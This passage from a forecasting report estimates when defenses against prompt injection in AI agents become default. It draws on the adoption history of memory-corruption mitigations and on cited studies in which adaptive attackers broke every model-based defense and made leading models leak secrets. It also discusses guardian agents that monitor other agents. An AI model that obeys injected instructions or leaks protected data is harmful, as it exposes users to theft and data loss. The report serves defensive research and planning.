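| Containment | 2023 | 2030–31 | Sandboxing in Firefox after Chrome, 9 years | 2032 |
| Data-flow control | 2025 | 2032–33 | Prepared statements, at least 12 years | 2037 or later |

The general median puts all three defenses within about two years of one another, which is hard to believe given how much they differ in cost and in the tasks they break. Using only the closest precedents moves training one to six years earlier, containment one or two years later, and data-flow control at least four years later. The median also leaves out mitigations that never became default, such as taint tracking, so even 2037 could be optimistic for a system that tracks everything an agent reads. A version limited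 to messages, uploads and payments could arrive much sooner.

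## Estimating adoption curves for agent defenses

Reference class forecasting starts with how similar past cases turned out and only then considers what is special about the new one. Here the past cases are the memory-corruption mitigations, and the outcome to predict is how long a mitigation takes to become default on two of Windows, Linux and phones. This threshold was chosen because the forecast questions are also about a majority of products. Four of the six mitigations with a usable record reached it, after 6, 7, 8 and 13 years. Memory tagging had not reached it after 11 years, nor had shadow stacks after 21.

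### Counting the unfinished cases

The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use to study survival times, handles censored cases by counting each one for as long as anyone observed it. It works through the lags from shortest to longest. Wherever a mitigation became default, it multiplies the share still waiting by the fraction of the remaining cases that went on waiting:

*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over all lags up to *t*

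Here *n* is the number of mitigations that had waited at least that long, *d* is the number that became default at that point, and *S*(*t*) is the share still not default after *t* years.

| Lag | Still waiting just before (*n*) | Became default | Share default afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 6 | ASLR | 17% |
| 7 years | 5 | Non-executable memory | 33% |
| 8 years | 4 | Stack canaries | 50% |
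| 13 years | 2 | Control-flow integrity | 75% |

Memory tagging drops out of the count after 11 years. Only control-flow integrity and shadow stacks are left by year 13, so one success that year halves the share still waiting. Ignoring the two unfinished cases would have raised the estimated chance of becoming default within eight years from 50 to 75 percent.

The median lag, the first by which at least half of the cases have become default, is eight years. The curve stays at exactly 50 percent from year 8 to year 13, so one more slow case would move the median to 13. The standard error at eight years is about 20 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent.

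Adding the six designs that never became default, such as taint tracking and PointGuard, changes the result far more. The curve then levels off at 34 percent after 13 years, so it has no median.

### Predicting past mitigations

One check on the method is to leave out each completed mitigation in turn and predict it from the other five.

| Mitigation left out | Predicted lag | Predicted year | Actual year | Error |
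|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | 13 years | 2011 | 2006 | 5 years too late |
| Non-executable memory | 13 years | 2010 | 2004 | 6 years too late |
| ASLR | 13 years | 2014 | 2007 | 7 years too late |
| Control-flow integrity | 8 years | 2013 | 2018 | 5 years too early |

These predictions are poor, and they use information a forecaster at the time would not have had. Someone predicting control-flow integrity at the start of 2008 would have had three completed lags to work from, of 6, 7 and 8 years. The obvious forecast would have been 2012, give or take a year, but the actual year was 2018. Including designs not yet adopted in 2008 would have moved the forecast only to 2013.

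The 2008 forecaster was wrong because the defenses in the three known cases all added little overhead and worked with most programs, while control-flow integrity in its original form did neither. This suggests that a forecast date for an agent defense needs a range of well over five years on each side if it rests only on the general record, and that the defense's overhead and the tasks it breaks should count for more than the average lag.

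### How fast a defense spreads

The Kaplan–Meier curve gives the chance that one defense has passed a milestone. A separate question is how fast the share of products with a defense grows once some have it. Forecasters often use the logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

*F*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

*F*(*t*) is the share of products at time *t*, *t*₀ is the date when it reaches half, and *k* sets the speed. The time needed to go from a share *a* to a share *b* is

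(ln(*b*/(1 − *b*)) − ln(*a*/(1 − *a*))) / *k*

The AI Agent Index found a documented defense against prompt injection for 7 of 30 agents at the end of 2025. The log-odds of that share are ln(7/23) = −1.19, and the log-odds of 90 percent are ln(9) = 2.20, a difference of 3.39. At *k* = 0.6 a year, reaching 90 percent takes 3.39/0.6 = 5.6 years, until the summer of 2031. At *k* = 1.2, it takes 2.8 years, until the autumn of 2028.

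Those two rates are only illustrations. Surveys of Windows programs such as Cevik's can't be used to estimate a better one, because no two of them measured the same thing. The dates on which operating systems adopted each mitigation can give a rough rate. If OpenBSD, Windows, Linux and phones are counted as four products, a mitigation covers a quarter of them when the first adopts it and three-quarters when the third does. On a logistic curve, going from a quarter to three-quarters takes 2.2/*k* years.

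| Mitigation | First of four | Third of four | Implied *k* per year | Time from 7 in 30 to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | 2003 | 2004 | 2.2 | 1.5 years |
| Stack canaries | 2003 | 2006 | 0.73 | 4.6 years |
| ASLR | 2003 | 2007 | 0.55 | 6.2 years |
| Control-flow integrity | 2015 | 2023 | 0.27 | 12.3 years |

The median rate is about 0.64, close to the slower illustration. At that rate, agent defenses would reach 90 percent adoption in the spring of 2031. The full range of rates gives dates from mid-2027 to 2038. These dates are probably skewed early, because memory tagging and shadow stacks have not reached a third product and so have no rate to include.

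The starting share is also uncertain, because the Index counted documented defenses, not defenses in use. If only four of the seven agents had theirs on by default, reaching 90 percent would take 6.3 years at the median rate instead of 5.3. The count could also be too low. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a study based on a public attack contest, mentions that some vendors run protective filters by default on the interfaces developers use to access their models. The organizers had to ask for these filters to be switched off. If counting such filters raised the number of agents with a defense to 12 of 30, the time would fall to 4.1 years. Either correction changes the estimate less than the choice of *k* does.

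### Outside pressure and imitation

A logistic curve can never leave zero, because its growth depends on products that already have the defense. That makes it useless for data-flow control, which none of the eight agents in the forecast questions is known to have. The Bass model, which marketing researchers developed for sales of new products, adds a second source of growth. Among the products that still lack the defense, the fraction adopting it per year is

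*p* + *q* × *F*(*t*)

The term *p* stands for outside influence, such as a law, an attack in the news or a large customer's demand. The term *q* stands for imitation of competitors. When *p* is zero, the model becomes the logistic curve with *k* = *q*.

Suppose *q* is 0.6, roughly the historical rate, and *p* is 0.05. If two of the eight agents have a defense, reaching five takes 2.2 years. If a new law raises *p* to 0.20, it takes 1.5 years. If none of them has a defense, the same law cuts the time from 4.8 years to 2.5. Outside pressure saves more time when there are fewer earlier adopters to imitate.

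The values of *p* are invented, because four completed mitigations are too few to separate outside influence from imitation. The model also assumes that a working defense is ready and makers only have to choose it, which is not yet true of data-flow control.

### Dates for the three questions

The general record is so imprecise that the present state of the eight agents should carry a lot of weight where it is informative.

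For model training, two companies could supply the required majority of five, since OpenAI makes three of the eight agents and Anthropic makes two. GPT-6 Astra already meets the 10 percent limit by Gray Swan's estimate. OpenAI would still have to make Astra or an equally resistant successor the default in all three products, and an outside test would have to show that Anthropic's default model passes too. Staufer and colleagues found third-party testing for only 3 of 30 agents, but all three (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex) came from these two companies. On this evidence alone, 2027 is a reasonable guess.

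There is also a real chance that the answer comes much later. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker spent hundreds of rounds adapting its attempts to extract secrets, and every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret with their default safety settings on. The forecast question sets an easier test of 15 attempts, but a tester using fresh adaptive attacks could still push today's best models over the limit.

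Containment also looks close. At least five of the eight agents (Claude Code, Codex, ChatGPT's agent mode, dots and Muse) can run code or commands. If the other three cannot, only three agents need to qualify. Muse appears to qualify, and ChatGPT's agent mode may, since Staufer and colleagues describe its terminal as having limited network access. Each dot has its own computer, but it is unclear how far OpenAI restricts its connections. This also suggests 2027, but answering the question requires evidence on details that makers often leave out.

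The table combines this with two other inputs. The first, the general record, is the year of each defense's first suitable design plus the eight-year median. The second is the closest precedents from the previous section, using the middle of the range for ASLR. For training and containment, the present state gets half the weight and the other two inputs get a quarter each, with fractions of a year dropped. For data-flow control, the estimate is the average of the two historical dates. All the estimates are this reference's own.

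| Question | General record | Closest precedent | Present state | Median estimate | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | 2032 | 2028 | 2027 | **2028** | 2027–2033 |
| Containment | 2031 | 2032 | 2027 | **2029** | 2027–2036 |
| Data-flow control | 2033 | 2037 | No agent known to qualify | **2035** | 2030 to after 2050 |

Each range runs from the year by which the chance passes 10 percent to the year by which it passes 90 percent. The ranges are judgments, informed by the five-to-seven-year errors in the check above. They are narrower for training and containment because evidence about the agents themselves limits the error from relying on the historical record.

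| Question | Chance by end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | 35% | 55% | 80% | 93% |
| Containment | 20% | 40% | 65% | 88% |
| Data-flow control | 2% | 4% | 12% | 50% |

The estimate for data-flow control is lower because taint tracking never became default, and neither did most designs in the wider record. It is higher because the question covers only messages, uploads and payments, where a rule would interrupt fewer tasks. There is still about a one in four chance that such a control will not reach a majority of agents by 2050, perhaps because makers find something cheaper that provides enough of the same protection.

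### What moves the dates

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The first three changes follow from the arithmetic above. The others are judgments and assume the event happens in 2027.

| Assumption | Model training | Containment | Data-flow control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2028 | 2029 | 2035 |
| Different starting date | 2029 | 2030 | 2033 |
| General record only | 2032 | 2031 | 2033 |
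| Closest precedent only | 2028 | 2032 | 2037 |
| Running cost falls tenfold | 2028 | 2029 | 2034 |
| Major injection attack | 2028 | 2028 | 2034 |
| Court makes a maker pay for stolen money | 2028 | 2028 | 2033 |

The curves could instead start in 2025 for training, when Meta SecAlign appeared; in 2025 for containment, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent; and in 2023 for data-flow control, when Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern. These starting dates would shift the estimated dates by one or two years. The choice of reference class matters more, because a class that includes the abandoned designs gives no median date for data-flow control.

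Cheaper computing would do little to speed adoption of training or containment, because they add almost nothing to the cost of each task. It would help data-flow control only somewhat, because the larger obstacle is that agents using it can no longer complete some tasks. If an independent test showed that an agent with data-flow control could complete nearly all the open-ended tasks that an undefended agent can, the median forecast for adoption of data-flow control would move to about 2031, even at today's computing prices.

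Defenses vary widely in how much they reduce an agent's usefulness. In *VeriGrey* (2026), which presents a tool for finding injections that work, adding a detector cut the share of tasks an agent completed from 85.0 to 50.4 percent when it was not under attack. *LivePI* (2026) reports that a two-layer defense that plugs into OpenClaw interfered very little with the agent on 123 everyday tasks, though the researchers had written seven extra policy rules for the wallets, mailboxes and firewalls in their attack tests. A maker shipping one default to millions of people could not tailor the rules in this way.

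A major attack would bring forward adoption of containment by a year and of data-flow control by at most a year. The Bass arithmetic implies a larger shift for data-flow control, but no such control is ready to turn on. Both shifts are also smaller because the main estimates already include some chance of an attack.

A liability ruling would increase adoption of data-flow control more than an attack would, provided the ruling covered stolen money. It would make agent makers liable for the kind of theft that data-flow control guards against, and that liability would remain after news coverage faded.

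### Forecasts by others

The forecasts below, published by other people, are about prompt injection but not about when a defense will be on by default. The closest is a question on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking* asks when a leading model that anyone can download will withstand both jailbreaks and prompt injection. To count, the model must have been available for a while without researchers publishing a way to break it. An undated snapshot gave a 51 percent chance by January 2027 and 83 percent by January 2030.

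Those odds look far too high for the near date, given how poorly every defense has fared against adaptive attackers. Only seven people had traded. The odds also concern only whether a strong defense exists, so a model could pass this test while most agents kept using a different model.

The 95 traders on an older Manifold question, *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* (2024), put the chance of a solution by the end of that year at 4 percent, although a program director at a British research agency had publicly predicted success. The question's creator doubted that companies would deploy a solution immediately, because jailbreaks did little damage and users disliked excessive restrictions. Prompt injection does more harm to users, so agent developers have a stronger motive to act on it, but the complaint about restrictions applies equally to agents.

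For *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, Jagielski (2025) polled about two dozen researchers at the ICLR machine learning conference on what the worst outcome of prompt injection would be that year. Most named malicious code or stolen data. Only one mentioned defenses, which Jagielski read as an unspoken belief that a complete solution would either not exist or not be deployed in 2025. One participant guessed that the year's damage would stay below $10 million.

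In January 2026, Willison predicted that the industry would "solve sandboxing" within a year (*LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, 2026). He argued that the technology already existed and mostly needed to become easier to use. Since then, OpenClaw has begun sandboxing commands by default, but Claude Code's local sandbox is still opt-in. Willison also acknowledges that every six months he predicts a headline-grabbing injection attack, and it never happens.

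That record is a reason not to build a forecast around an imminent catastrophe. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* stood at 21 percent, again with seven traders. A yes required more than $1 billion in damage, or a comparable collapse, at a company worth over $10 billion. An agent's own mistake would also count, so the chance of an injection causing such a loss must be lower.

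In March, the business research company Gartner (2026) predicted that more than half of enterprises would use AI security platforms by 2028. According to the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, Gartner's *Emerging Tech Impact Radar* forecasts that the share will grow from under 10 percent in 2025 to over 60 percent by 2030. On a logistic curve, the first forecast implies a growth rate of at least 0.73 a year, assuming the same 10 percent starting point in 2025, and the second implies at least 0.52. Both are close to the median rate for memory-corruption mitigations. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but both forecasts are for opt-in protection, since they cover separate products that businesses choose to install.

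Gartner (2025) forecasts that "guardian agents", which monitor other agents and can block their actions, will take 10 to 15 percent of the agent market by 2030. Claude Code's auto mode has a similar check built in. If more agent makers do the same, protection could spread while the separate market for guardian agents stays small.

### Weaknesses of the estimates

Four completed lags are a very small sample, and because they are not independent, they provide evidence closer to that of two or three separate histories. PaX developers introduced both ASLR and the full form of non-executable memory, Windows and Linux gained non-executable memory from the same new processors, and developers on each system watched the others.

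The agents are even more closely related. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in the Index relied on models from three families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. One company's decision can therefore change several products on the same day, so the share of defended agents will rise in jumps. A smooth curve fits jumps poorly, particularly with only eight agents. The share could also drop suddenly if one bad model release made several agents fail the training test together.

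Hindsight affects the choice of cases, since even the list of failures contains only those that a few surveys happened to discuss. It also affects the forecast questions, because the 10 percent limit for training was set after Astra's 8.5 percent result. A 5 percent limit would be just as defensible and would probably move the median about two years later.

The old lags, such as Mozilla's nine years with its sandbox, also include a lot of programming work that may now go much faster. Willison wrote in January that he typed less than a tenth of his code by hand, and that many expert programmers he knew worked the same way. If coding agents can restructure an agent product or write policies for hundreds of tools, data-flow control could arrive well before 2035. But faster programming would not help with tasks that can't follow a fixed plan, and it lets makers add risky new features just as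 quickly.

Finally, three forecasts are too few to show whether the method works. If containment arrives in 2029, either good reasoning or luck could explain the result, and 2034 would also fall within the forecast range. Judging the probabilities would take dozens of similar questions.

### Signs to watch

| Observable sign | Question | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| An outside test finds Anthropic's default model at or below 10% after 15 attempts | Model training | Earlier, perhaps settling it in 2027 |
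| New attacks push Astra or its successor above 10% | Model training | Later |
| Claude Code turns on its local sandbox and refuses to run commands without it | Containment | Earlier |
| Makers move hosted agents onto users' own computers with isolation optional | Containment | Later |
| One of the eight agents starts checking where a payment's recipient came from | Data-flow control | Earlier by several years |
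| No maker ships such a check by the end of 2028 | Data-flow control | Later |
| Insurers refuse to cover agents that lack a named defense | Containment, data-flow control | Earlier |
| Makers loosen a default after users complain | The defense concerned | Later |

*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in more than 41,000 runs and found that greater capability did not by itself make a model resistant to injection. The training estimate should therefore change only in response to new tests of resistance, not to widely reported capability gains.

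Counts of injections on the internet are also easy to misread. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a survey that found 15,300 injections across 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one in 78,000. Some came from people protecting their content or trying to identify bots. The paper's own research found that hidden text addressed to AI on the code-hosting site GitHub mostly directed a project's own agents. A rise in the total could just mean that more people use agents. Documented thefts would be much better evidence of pressure on agent makers.

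Spending on security is also ambiguous. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that the market for securing AI would grow from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $4.8 billion in 2027. Rapid growth shows that businesses are worried, which can push makers to improve their defaults. But it also means that businesses are paying for protection their agents did not come with. If spending on add-on defenses fell while agent use kept rising, that could be a sign that makers had started to include them.
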